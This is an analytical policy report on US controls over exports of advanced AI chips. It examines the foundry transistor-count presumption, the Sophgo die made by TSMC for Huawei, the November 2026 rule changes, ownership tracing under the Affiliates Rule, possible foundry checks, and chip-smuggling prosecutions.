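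By January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that this was not working. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the 3A090 thresholds, but the flag gave foundries no guidance on them. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have someone else package it into a product well over the limit. Some foundries had signed contracts that could stop them from analysing a customer's design file, and BIS considered it hard to derive a performance figure from such a file anyway.

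BIS looked for facts that a foundry could establish without trusting the customer. It described the node as "immediately verifiable by the foundry", and the foundry and the packaging company can work out the transistor count together. BIS called the result "objective, bright-line rules" and presented them partly as a way to help companies, which had repeatedly asked in comments on the earlier rules for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the thresholds.

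The argument about contracts is the weakest of these. A foundry writes its own terms, and a customer who objected to TSMC's would have few other foundries to turn to. But the general reasoning seems sound. A foundry that asks for a TPP figure has to rely on what the customer declares, which may be false, but it will have measured the die's area itself many times before the first wafer ships.

### Relying on the designer

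The quickest way to overcome the presumption still depends on a datasheet. The foundry may accept an approved or authorized designer's attestation that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a thresholds.

BIS's original list of approved designers had 33 companies. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. The others include Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, Japan's Sony and Germany's Infineon. The End-User Review Committee, a group of US agencies, reviews new applicants on factors such as their compliance record and ability to prevent diversion. Applicants must also agree to let US officials inspect their sites. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country cannot apply, because BIS thinks it might come under heavy pressure to give a foundry false information.

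Authorized designers are a looser category, meant to let business continue while companies apply for approval. To qualify, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS considers cooperative on export controls (Country Groups A:1 and A:5). Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry certain information about itself, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

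No official has to approve an authorized designer in advance. A front company in Taipei that concealed its Chinese owner could therefore have its datasheet accepted, much as Sophgo presumably did, unless the foundry's own checks exposed it. This is probably the most serious gap in the January 2025 rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) always meant it to be temporary. The open-ended status was due to lapse on 13 April 2026. A week earlier, the agency's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, to give companies longer to apply and BIS longer to process applications. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

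After 31 December, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. A company that applies on that day would keep its status until 29 June 2027. Read literally, the wording penalises early applicants: a company that applied on 1 June 2026 and is still waiting would lose its status after 31 December, because its 180 days ran out in November. BIS rewrote parts of the same provision that month but mentioned no new deadline in its summary of the changes.

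For a real AI chip, approved status does not remove the need for a licence. Nvidia's datasheet for the H200 shows that it falls under 3A090.a. However, a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets companies move controlled chips between private-sector sites outside Macau and the D:5 countries for development, production or storage. In January 2025, BIS restricted the exception so that 3A090.a chips qualify only if their designer is approved or authorized. The exception remained in place after the November 2026 changes, according to Morrison Foerster.

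### Counting after packaging

Until November 2026, a designer that was neither approved nor authorized could still have its chips made without a licence if they were small enough and either the foundry or an approved packaging company vouched for their size. The foundry could do so only if it packaged the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The list of approved packaging companies began with 24 names, including the large contractors Amkor and ASE as well as TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

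Whoever packages the chip has to supply the transistor count, because a single die is a poor guide to the finished product. Two dies of 20 billion transistors each would pass separately, but in one package they make a 40-billion-transistor processor. BIS therefore sets its limits on the "aggregated approximated transistor count", the sum for all the advanced logic dies in the final package. A foundry that ships bare wafers to a packaging company in China cannot use either option, however small the chip.

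The limits depend on whether the package contains HBM and on the year in which the shipment is completed. In the February 2025 text from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the count must be below these figures:

| Shipment completed in | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion, as written |
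| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The limit for chips without HBM rises because ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation. The entry for 2028 looks like a mistake. BIS set a limit for shipments "completed in 2027" and another for 2029 onwards, but none for 2028, so only the basic limit of 30 billion applies that year. BIS presumably meant the 35-billion limit for 2027 to cover 2028 as well.

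A worse error comes a few lines later, in a paragraph that should restate the presumption for chips above the limits but says "below" instead. A foundry following it to the letter would presume that small chips are the controlled ones. BIS's own explanation a month earlier was correct, and foundries can probably ignore the error, but it weakens confidence in a rule meant to be easy to apply.

BIS offers two ways of counting. The simple one is multiplication:

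approximate transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. Real chips are less tightly packed, so the method tends to overestimate, sometimes by a lot. This is deliberate, because a chip that passes on an overestimate will also pass on the true figure. For borderline cases, the foundry may instead run standard verification software on the layout file and count the transistors directly. BIS says some contracts bar foundries from accessing that file, so a customer with a borderline chip would have to give permission.

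### A phone chip and the Sophgo die

Xiaomi's XRING O1 is a phone processor that the Chinese company designed itself and launched in May 2025. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, and the die measures about 109 square millimetres. Published estimates of the density of that process vary, but 200 million transistors per square millimetre is a fair round number:

109 × 200 million ≈ 21.8 billion

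That estimate is well below 30 billion, so the chip passes without anyone opening the layout file. Xiaomi's own figure is 19 billion, so the estimate is too high. Xiaomi is headquartered in Beijing and therefore cannot be an approved or authorized designer, but under the January 2025 rule TSMC could still supply this chip without a licence if TSMC or an approved company packaged it.

The die that Sophgo ordered measures 665.61 square millimetres. For TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a common estimate of the density is 91 million transistors per square millimetre:

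665.61 × 91 million ≈ 60.6 billion

The die exceeds the transistor limit by a factor of two, and it would also have failed a count from the layout. Nvidia's A100, a comparable AI processor on the same generation of TSMC technology, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or about 66 million per square millimetre. At that density the Sophgo die would have about 44 billion transistors, still well over the limit. Because the designer was Chinese and the count was this high, TSMC would have needed a licence, whatever Sophgo said about the chip's speed or purpose.

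The second estimate also suggests why the old red flag may have failed. If the die had about 44 billion transistors, it was below the 50-billion threshold, and TSMC could have reasoned that the flag did not apply, especially if it was delivering wafers without memory attached. The multiplication method would have given 60.6 billion and triggered the flag, but in 2023 BIS had not yet prescribed a method.

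### Chips that the count gets wrong

A transistor count measures how much circuitry a chip has, while TPP measures how fast the chip can do one kind of arithmetic. The two often rise together, but a chip can have a high transistor count and a low TPP, or the reverse.

Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor from 2021, has 57 billion transistors, probably more than the Sophgo die had. Its graphics section performs about 10.4 trillion 32-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 330, and the chip's other units would not bring the total close to 1,600. Apple is an approved designer, so its datasheet is enough to clear the chip. If a start-up in Singapore designed an identical chip, it would exceed the transistor limit and the start-up would have to seek approval or a licence, even though nobody would use the chip to train a large AI model.

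The opposite error, in which a controlled chip passes the transistor test, is more worrying for enforcement. The Sophgo die delivered about 9.4 TPP per square millimetre. If a designer kept the same architecture and process but cut the die to 320 square millimetres, it would have 320 × 91 million ≈ 29.1 billion transistors by BIS's simple method, just inside the limit. Its TPP would be about 3,000, but its performance density would still be 9.4, well above the 5.92 threshold, so it would be a 3A090.a chip if it was meant for data centres.

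| Chip | Estimated transistors | Below 30 billion? | TPP | Within 3A090.a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi XRING O1 | 19–22 billion | Yes | Below 1,000 | No |
| Apple M1 Max | 57 billion | No | Below 1,000 | No |
| Die ordered by Sophgo | 44–61 billion | No | 6,250 | Yes |
| Same design at 320 mm² | 21–29 billion | Yes | 3,000 | Yes, if for data centres |

Slightly more than two of the small dies, each in its own package, would match the computing power of one Sophgo die. Each package could also include HBM, because memory matters only for the higher limits that start in 2027. Newer designs widen the gap. The H200 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, so a chip with the same balance of circuitry and just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, which also exceeds the main threshold. On that newer process, the chip would probably fail the multiplication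 method, but it would pass if the foundry counted transistors from the layout.

BIS wrote in January 2025 that a package below the limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. These figures suggest otherwise, at least for a designer who is trying to get under the limit. The damage is reduced because splitting a processor into smaller packages forces more data to travel between chips, which makes it harder to train large models. Passing the count also removes only the presumption, so the small die would still need a licence if its true performance put it in 3A090.a. A foundry that noticed rows of arithmetic units and connections for HBM would have trouble claiming ignorance.

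A better test would assess performance more directly. The foundry could count the arithmetic units in the layout and assume the highest clock rate that the process allows, which would give an upper limit on TPP without the designer's help. Packaging companies usually test finished chips and could run them at full speed. Either method would take more work than a multiplication, and the foundry would need a contract that allowed these checks, but it could limit the extra work to chips that have an HBM connection or a die above a certain size.

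### Doubts about the rule after May 2025

BIS published the Foundry Due Diligence Rule one day after the AI Diffusion Rule and wrote the two to fit together. The presumption classifies a chip as a 3A090.a item, and another part of the regulations sets the licence requirements for those items. The AI Diffusion Rule had just changed that part to require a licence for 3A090.a chips going anywhere in the world. In February 2025 BIS confirmed that, from 31 January, chips under the presumption needed a licence for every destination, while other 3A090.a chips still needed one only for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

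In May 2025 the Trump administration gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule but did not withdraw the foundry rule, which left foundries unsure how much of the foundry rule still applied. For example, the regulations still required TSMC to have a licence to deliver a large chip made for an unapproved designer in Singapore, but that requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had said it would not enforce. The position was clearer for China, because the older licence requirement for D:5 countries did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule.

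BIS's postponement of the designers' deadline in April 2026 indicates that it considered the foundry rule still in force, since the postponement would have been pointless if the presumption had lapsed. It doesn't show whether BIS was making foundries comply, and Representative Moolenaar evidently doubted that it was when he asked about further diversion in his letter of 6 August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* presented the letter as a call for the government to enforce a Biden-era control.

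The letter does not show that foundries were breaking the rule, and there is some evidence that TSMC was applying at least part of it. According to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, TSMC had been checking the technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs to see whether they fell outside US controls. The report also cites an unnamed source with direct knowledge, who said that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026. Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

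Those two statements are compatible. At 91 million transistors per square millimetre, a 7-nanometre die passes the simple test if it is smaller than about 330 square millimetres, and quite capable AI chips fit in that area. Chinese designers may have been using the rule exactly as BIS wrote it.

### The routes closed in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the foundry presumption in its rule of 19 November 2026 and made it harder to overcome. According to its summary, the rule leaves fewer "pathways" for chip designers in places that face a licence requirement for AI chips. BIS says this is meant to give the government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced foundries in third countries.

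South Korea's *Electronic Times* gives the details. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, BIS closed both routes that rely on a transistor count: packaging by the foundry and packaging by an approved company. They are closed to a designer if it is located in, or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in, any of these places:

- a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, which includes China and Russia
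- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, the five countries that BIS singled out in the same rule for their high risk of diversion

A designer headquartered in Singapore can still apply to become an approved designer, but it cannot be an authorized one because Singapore is not in the required country groups. A Chinese designer can be neither, so all three routes are closed to Chinese companies. Moving a Chinese company's design office to Kuala Lumpur would not help, because the location of its parent's headquarters also counts. Designers elsewhere, such as an unapproved start-up in Germany, can still use the transistor count.

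The *Electronic Times* report says the change is meant to stop a Chinese investor from setting up a front company in South-East Asia, dividing an AI chip into pieces that each have fewer than 30 billion transistors, and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. BIS could have fixed this weakness, described above, with a stricter test of the chip. It instead excluded the designers, which is simpler to apply but relies on the foundry to correctly identify the designer and its ultimate parent. A front company in Taiwan or Japan with a well-hidden owner would escape the new restriction.

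The calculation that mattered for Xiaomi's phone chip on 18 November became irrelevant the next day. TSMC now needs a licence to supply the chip, even though its 19 billion transistors are well under the limit and nobody suggests it is meant for a data centre. It is hard to predict how BIS will treat an application. BIS has applied a presumption of denial to requests to send 3A090.a chips to China from a third country, but it designed that policy for real AI processors. A refusal would be hard to justify for a phone chip that falls under 3A090.a only because the foundry must presume it does.

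### TSMC's pause and the burden on ordinary chips

Within a day, TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, the *Financial Times* reported on 19 November. Reuters confirmed the outline for TSMC the next day, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to the version in The Straits Times, TSMC told staff to halt affected orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US export licence. Chinese designers may generally use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said publicly that it would comply with the new regulations "as applicable" and that it did not comment on market rumours.

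The internal guidance goes further than the presumption requires. The presumption has never covered TSMC's 28-nanometre chips, with or without HBM, because their transistors are planar. TSMC also wants closer scrutiny of its customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders that arrive through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. It has good reason to be cautious, since the Sophgo investigation is apparently unresolved.

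Older processes are a poor substitute. If 28-nanometre technology fits about 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, a chip with the XRING O1's 19 billion would need a die of more than 600 square millimetres, nearly the size of the one in Huawei's Ascend processors. Such a chip would be too large to be practical in a phone and would drain the battery very quickly. Many television and car chips are simpler and could move to an older process, though only after a redesign that would typically take a year or more.

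The main objection to the November change is that the controls now threaten chips for phones, televisions and cars. Morales (2026) points out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are a decade old. The January 2025 rule avoided most of this harm because a chip with few enough transistors could pass regardless of who designed it. Foundries and packaging companies lose business too. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, and the *Electronic Times* notes that the designers who relied on these routes were mostly small and medium-sized firms without approved status.

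BIS's estimates of the paperwork have been optimistic from the start. In January 2025 it predicted 375 additional licence applications a year, plus 1,704 other submissions that would take companies a total of 385 hours. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, for work that includes investigating who owns a chip designer and whether its address is real. BIS also argued that most of the foundries' revenue came from customers in Taiwan and the cooperative country groups, who could keep ordering without a licence. That was a reasonable defence of the original rule, and it still holds for those customers.

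The November rule does little to ease the transition. Shipments already on their way could qualify for a 30-day grace period, subject to conditions, according to Morrison Foerster, but wafers still in the factory could not. An advanced chip typically takes around three months to make, so on 19 November TSMC probably had many unfinished wafers for customers who had passed the test when they ordered.

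## Finding out who a chip designer works for

A foundry can count the transistors on a die without the customer's help, but since November 2026 it can rely on that count only if it also knows where the designer and its ultimate parent are based. In the summary of its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says foreign foundries must look for any "direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. Company registers usually show ownership, but they may not show control, because a designer can place orders for a company that holds none of its shares.

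### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

The January 2025 rule included a questionnaire about "authorized" designers, whose datasheets a foundry may accept before BIS has approved them. The foundry answers 21 yes-or-no questions about each designer. A "yes" counts as a red flag until the foundry has resolved it and written down how.

Seven questions check whether the company is what it appears to be, such as whether it lacks a website, has an invalid address, or has far fewer employees in public records than it claims. Three more concern the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties, including whether the designer shares senior managers or technical leaders with anyone on it. Another three cover parents, subsidiaries, ultimate owners and other parties to the deal. The last eight are about the order, including whether the quantity is out of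 proportion to the company's size, whether the customer is overpaying, and whether money is coming from an uninvolved company in a third country.

These questions would expose a carelessly built shell company, but a well-built one can have a real office and a registered domain for very little money. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an authorized designer, but it is still a useful test of the form. It was a working, unlisted company, and an AI chip suited its line of work. Sophgo would have answered "yes" to the question about Chinese owners, which TSMC already knew. Many honest Taiwanese designers would give the same answer, because the question also covers subsidiaries. Sophgo should also have answered "yes" to the question about quantity, which would have been more useful. None of the 21 questions is about whether the design resembles someone else's.

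Every quarter the foundry sends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the completed form, the designer's contact details, and the names and quantities of the chips it sold. BIS made foundries responsible for reporting because there are far fewer of them than designers. Reports are due 30 days after the quarter ends, so BIS may not learn of a shipment until four months after it left. That would still be early enough to interrupt a scheme that ran for more than a year, if someone at BIS compared the quantities with the designer's known sales.

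However, the reported quantities cover chips "classified under" 3A090.a, and a dishonest designer's datasheet would place its chip outside that entry. A foundry that read the text narrowly could therefore leave the chip out of the report. BIS probably meant to include every chip covered by the presumption, since nearby lines refer to chips "presumed" to be in 3A090.a.

### The warning signs BIS gave foundries

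According to BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a company generally has no duty to "go behind" what a customer tells it unless it sees a red flag. If it sees one, it must inquire and then weigh all the information again. If it still has doubts, it should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS.

A company is not allowed to "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing the end user. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's. If an engineer at a foundry recognises a barred company's design, the foundry may be liable even if the sales department never hears about it.

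The most relevant warning is a short answer that BIS (2022) published for foundries that August, before Sophgo placed its orders in 2023. BIS called it a red flag when a new customer submits a design similar to one the foundry previously received from a company on the Entity List, and suggested that foundries compare incoming layout files with their library of earlier ones. Sophgo's order fits that description because it closely resembled the Ascend 910.

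BIS wrote only that foundries "should consider" this comparison, so TSMC did not break a rule if it skipped the step. But the advice makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of fraud. It is also hard to reconcile with BIS's later explanation that customers' contracts could stop foundries from analysing design files.

BIS added eight more red flags in December 2024, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). One is a new customer whose managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. Another is a new customer that requests something the supplier designed or modified for a customer now on the list. This last flag comes very close to describing the Sophgo order, but BIS published it two months after the teardown.

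### Subsidiaries, sister companies and fronts

A branch of a listed company is legally part of that company, so the restrictions apply to a branch in the same country even if it trades under another name. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, and BIS has traditionally applied the restrictions to it only if the subsidiary was also listed. A sister company shares an owner with the listed company but does not belong to it. A front company acts on the listed company's behalf, perhaps for a fee, and the two may have no shareholder in common.

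BIS was concerned that listed companies could set up new firms faster than it could list them. Its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, therefore extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together hold 50% or more, directly or indirectly. BIS copied this test from the US Treasury's financial sanctions.

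| Customer | Restricted while the rule is suspended? | Restricted under the Affiliates Rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company, or its branch in the same country | Yes | Yes |
| Subsidiary, at least 50% in listed hands | Only if BIS lists it | Yes |
| Sister company with the same unlisted parent | Only if BIS lists it | Only if BIS lists it, but the link is a red flag |
| Front company with no ownership link | Only if BIS lists it | Only if BIS lists it |

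The table shows whom the restrictions cover automatically. If a front buys chips for a listed company, the sale needs a licence under either version of the rules, because the listed company is still the real purchaser or end user. But it is difficult to find out whom a buyer is acting for.

The Affiliates Rule also changed what sellers must do when they know that a listed party owns part of a customer. They must establish the percentage, and if they cannot, they must resolve the doubt another way, apply for a licence or find an exception that fits. A seller who makes a mistake in good faith can still face a civil penalty. The law firm ArentFox Schiff called the duty to investigate "eye-popping" in *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*. The screening company Kharon found that such a rule would cover thousands of additional subsidiaries, few of them named on any government list.

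The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it six weeks later, from 10 November, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS estimated in the suspension notice that companies would file 245 fewer licence applications over the year (Federal Register, 2025). That is a small number compared with thousands of subsidiaries, which suggests that BIS expected most sellers to drop these customers rather than apply. BIS gave no reason when it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, and it has yet to consider the public's comments on the rule.

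The suspension matters less for AI chips because the separate ownership test for 3A090 chips already requires a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China. That test covers Huawei's subsidiaries wherever they are. The Affiliates Rule would add more for chips below the performance thresholds, and for subsidiaries of listed companies based outside the D:5 countries.

### Working through an ownership chain

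Suppose a listed Chinese company owns 60% of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 30% of a chip designer in Taipei. Another listed company owns 20% of the designer, and the designer's founders own the remaining 50%.

Multiplying the stakes gives the wrong answer:

60% × 30% + 20% = 38%

Under the Affiliates Rule, the holding company is itself restricted because a listed company owns more than half of it. Its whole 30% stake therefore counts:

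30% + 20% = 50%

The designer is restricted, and a foundry needs whatever licence would apply to the listed owners. If their terms differ, the strictest apply.

If the listed company reduces its share of the holding company from 60% to 49%, the holding company is no longer restricted. Its 30% stake in the designer no longer counts, which leaves a total of 20%. The designer is therefore no longer restricted either, although the listed company's economic interest in it has fallen only from 18% to 14.7%. BIS would treat the remaining links as a red flag. It also asked for comments on whether to set the threshold below 50%, which would cover some such arrangements.

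Finally, suppose the founders buy out both outside investors and then agree to order wafers for the listed company. The sum is now zero, so no ownership threshold would reveal the arrangement, even though the listed company may direct the designer more firmly than when the designer had a Chinese shareholder.

Sophgo appears to belong in this last category. There is no public evidence that Huawei owned any of it, so the Affiliates Rule would probably not have affected TSMC's orders even if it had been in force in 2023.

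### What banks do that foundries do not

Banks have dealt with front companies for much longer than foundries have. When a company opens an account, a US bank generally has to identify each person who owns 25% or more of the company, plus one person who runs it. The bank verifies their identities, for example from a passport, but it can usually accept the customer's word that they are the real owners. A bank, like a foundry, can therefore miss a nominee, someone who holds shares for another person.

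Banks have an advantage over foundries after the account is open. They see the customer's payments for years, must report suspicious ones to the Treasury, and may share suspicions of money laundering with other banks under legal protection. A foundry sees its customer's orders and the account that pays for them, but not the customer's sales. It could still ask where the money came from. If Huawei was advancing the roughly $500 million for Sophgo's orders, Sophgo would have needed a convincing story about some other source.

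### Checks that could have come before the first wafer

To verify who owns a chip designer, a foundry could require certified shareholder records, identify the ultimate owners and ask an outside firm to confirm them. Commercial databases already do some of this for financial sanctions, and BIS pointed to them when it defended the Affiliates Rule. But BIS conceded that information is scarce when the company under export restrictions is privately held, as Huawei is. Investigators in China also risk detention. In March 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five employees. In Sophgo's case, these checks would probably produce a correct chart of its shareholders that didn't include Huawei.

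Comparing layouts, as BIS suggested in 2022, would probably have worked much better. A layout file describes a chip as blocks nested inside larger blocks, with coordinates for every shape. Looking for exact matches would be useless, because small edits would defeat it and honest customers of the same foundry share many of its standard blocks. A better tool would compare larger features, such as the size of the arithmetic block, how often it repeats and where the memory connections sit.

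If TSMC still had the Ascend 910 file, this check could have alerted it in 2023, before it made the masks and Huawei received any dies. The check doesn't work if the barred company was never the foundry's customer, because the foundry then has nothing to compare the design with. BIS could partly solve that by giving foundries reference images from teardowns, which now exist for the Ascend 910B. A barred company could still redesign its chip to avoid a match, but that would take time and engineering work.

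A foundry can work out how many finished products an order implies and ask who is buying them. A designer selling 100,000 single-die cards a year needs about 1,700 wafers a year, assuming 58 good dies per wafer, the yield that fits the higher estimate of Sophgo's orders. Sophgo bought perhaps 50,000 wafers in two years, roughly 15 times that rate. At the same yield, those wafers would have produced 2.9 million dies, several times the number of Ascend processors Huawei shipped in 2024, so Sophgo would have needed to be one of China's largest sellers of AI chips.

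The first order may have looked normal, so this test would probably have revealed the problem only as orders accumulated, in late 2023 or 2024. A front could also forge purchase orders, and start-ups have no sales history to check. Sophgo's links to Bitmain, whose business involves very large chip orders, might have made the volume seem less strange. A foundry could reduce some of these problems by calling the customer's largest buyers directly.

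An independent auditor visiting a chip designer would look for evidence that its own engineers had designed the chip. A real project leaves years of source code, simulation results and failed versions. If Sophgo had received a finished layout from elsewhere, it would have had trouble producing that history. TSMC could have insisted on an audit before production. But Sophgo had real engineers who could have helped fake the records, and the auditor would have needed access to the files that designers guard most closely.

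### Checks that start after delivery

The rules on high-bandwidth memory offer a model for tracking dies. Since December 2024, a licence exception has let companies based in the United States or allied countries send this memory to packaging sites if they track what they send and what comes back. The company must resolve any discrepancy or report it to BIS, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub.

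A foundry could keep the same kind of account for large dies. If it ships 1,000 wafers with 58 good dies each, it has delivered 58,000 dies. The packaging company might later report 52,000 finished processors, 4,000 failures and 1,000 dies in stock. The designer would have to explain what happened to the other 1,000. Packaging losses vary, so a foundry would need to allow some margin and investigate only large or recurring gaps.

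This could have exposed Sophgo within months of the first deliveries. Huawei was stockpiling dies, and most of them were probably still unpackaged when TechInsights opened the Atlas card in October 2024. Sophgo would have had to show its suppliers a growing stock of unused dies or falsely claim to have made finished products. The main weakness is that a Chinese packaging company could supply false figures. A foundry could reduce that risk by requiring packaging at a site that it or BIS can inspect.

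Sharing warnings between foundries would have come too late to stop the original orders, because no foundry is known to have been suspicious before the teardown, but it could have helped afterwards. Representative Moolenaar wrote in a letter from the House Select Committee on China that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. The public does not know which firms these are, and rival foundries may not know either.

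BIS took about three months after the teardown to list Sophgo itself. It gave "a risk of diversion to Huawei" as one of its reasons, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. During those months, a shared warning could have stopped Sophgo from taking the same design to Samsung.

Foundries that send warnings directly to each other raise a competition problem, since a handful of companies could coordinate whom to refuse. A wrongly accused start-up might also lose its only realistic suppliers. Sending warnings through BIS, which can already notify individual companies that a particular foreign-made item needs a licence, would be safer. BIS could check the evidence first and give the designer a way to appeal.

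### Making foundries liable without proof of knowledge

A tougher approach would make a foundry liable whenever its dies reach a listed company, regardless of what the foundry knew. This would give it a strong reason to do all the checks above. But it would also punish a foundry that had taken every reasonable precaution and still been deceived, and cautious foundries might refuse small or unfamiliar customers.

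The Sophgo case suggests that stricter liability would have a limited benefit. TSMC could already face a civil penalty for Sophgo's orders without proof that it knew about Huawei. That risk did not prevent the orders, perhaps because TSMC believed the chip was below the threshold. Stricter liability would matter more for a chip that is legal to sell to an ordinary customer but not to a company on the Entity List.

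British bribery law offers a compromise. A company is liable if someone bribes on its behalf, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Under a similar rule, the foundry would have to prove that it had compared the layout and investigated the volume, and the government would not have to prove what the foundry's staff suspected. BIS would have to specify the expected checks clearly, or foundries would again have to guess what was required.

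### Trade secrets, cost and lost business

A foundry already holds the complete layout of each chip it makes, because it cannot make the chip without it. Designers still have good reason to worry about who reads their files, since a layout can reveal years of work and a large foundry serves many direct competitors. To limit access, software could compare files inside the foundry and show staff only a similarity score, and a small review team would open a file only after a close match. Foundries would need to write this into their contracts, including permission to keep a barred customer's old designs for comparison. Requiring audits and sales records is more intrusive, so a foundry might reasonably do so only for large orders of AI-type chips.

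Foundries have reviewed customers more closely under pressure in the past. In late 2024, TSMC and Samsung were examining Chinese customers' wafer orders before going ahead with them, and DIGITIMES expected most long-standing customers to pass the review.

The relative cost of investigating a new designer depends heavily on the size of the order. If a thorough investigation cost $1 million, that would be 0.2% of a $500 million order, and 0.1% of the $1 billion penalty that TSMC may face. For a start-up ordering $2 million of prototypes, the same investigation would cost half as much as the order, which would be too expensive to justify. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents most of the US chip industry, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It also asked for relief for shared prototype wafers, with a possible limit of 600 bare dies or 10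 wafers per production run for each end user.

Those limits seem reasonable for the expensive checks, because 600 dies would not supply much of a data centre. But a foundry often first sees a new design in a prototype run, so that is the best time for an automated layout comparison, which costs little once the software exists.

The Semiconductor Industry Association also warned that controls were pushing customers towards suppliers outside the United States. This objection is weak for advanced foundries, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel all fall under the US rules and SMIC has little spare capacity. It is stronger for packaging, where there are many more competitors. The association pointed out that an approved packaging company has to vouch for a finished chip before the wafers arrive, with only the planned design to go on. Counting dies after packaging would avoid that problem, but a customer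 who disliked the extra reporting could take the work to a less demanding company.

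## Screening the buyers of finished chips and servers

Nvidia and the companies that build its processors into servers know what they are selling, so they don't need transistor counts. Their difficulty is knowing whether a buyer plans to resell the goods in China. Until November 2026 an ordinary company in Malaysia or Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence, so in many sales only the seller looked closely at the customer.

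Much of the public evidence about smuggling comes from criminal cases. Under the Trump administration, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by 16 November 2026, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reviews five prosecutions, which have led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. An indictment gives only the prosecution's side. These cases also cover only the people whom investigators caught, and more careful smugglers may work differently.

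### A property company that bought AI chips

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, the owners of Janford Realtor in Tampa, Florida, used the company as a front to buy Nvidia processors and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied processors through his electronics company in Alabama. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was living in Tampa on a student visa. Agents arrested all four in November 2025.

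The group allegedly exported 400 of Nvidia's A100 processors between October 2024 and January 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Prosecutors say none of the four applied for a licence.

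This operation was small compared with the later cases. The A100 dates from 2020 and has a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 limit. Together, 400 A100s have about the same TPP as 126 H200s, which would fill 16 servers.

A property company ordering AI processors was an unusually plain warning sign, though. BIS's general list of red flags has long included a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business, and its example, a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers, is very similar.

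However, Raymond sold directly to Janford, and prosecutors allege he was part of the scheme. His suppliers would have seen an electronics company buying electronics. To find Janford, they would have had to ask Raymond who his customer was, and he could have given a different name.

### Where the money came from

The Florida defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million by wire from China, compared with more than $50 million in a Texas investigation called Operation Gatekeeper.

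Operation Gatekeeper has produced convictions. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 processors. The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

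Hao Global's suppliers could not see the transfers from China into its account. They could have asked how a private Houston company was financing purchases that averaged about $20 million a month, but if it bought from several suppliers, each saw only part of that total.

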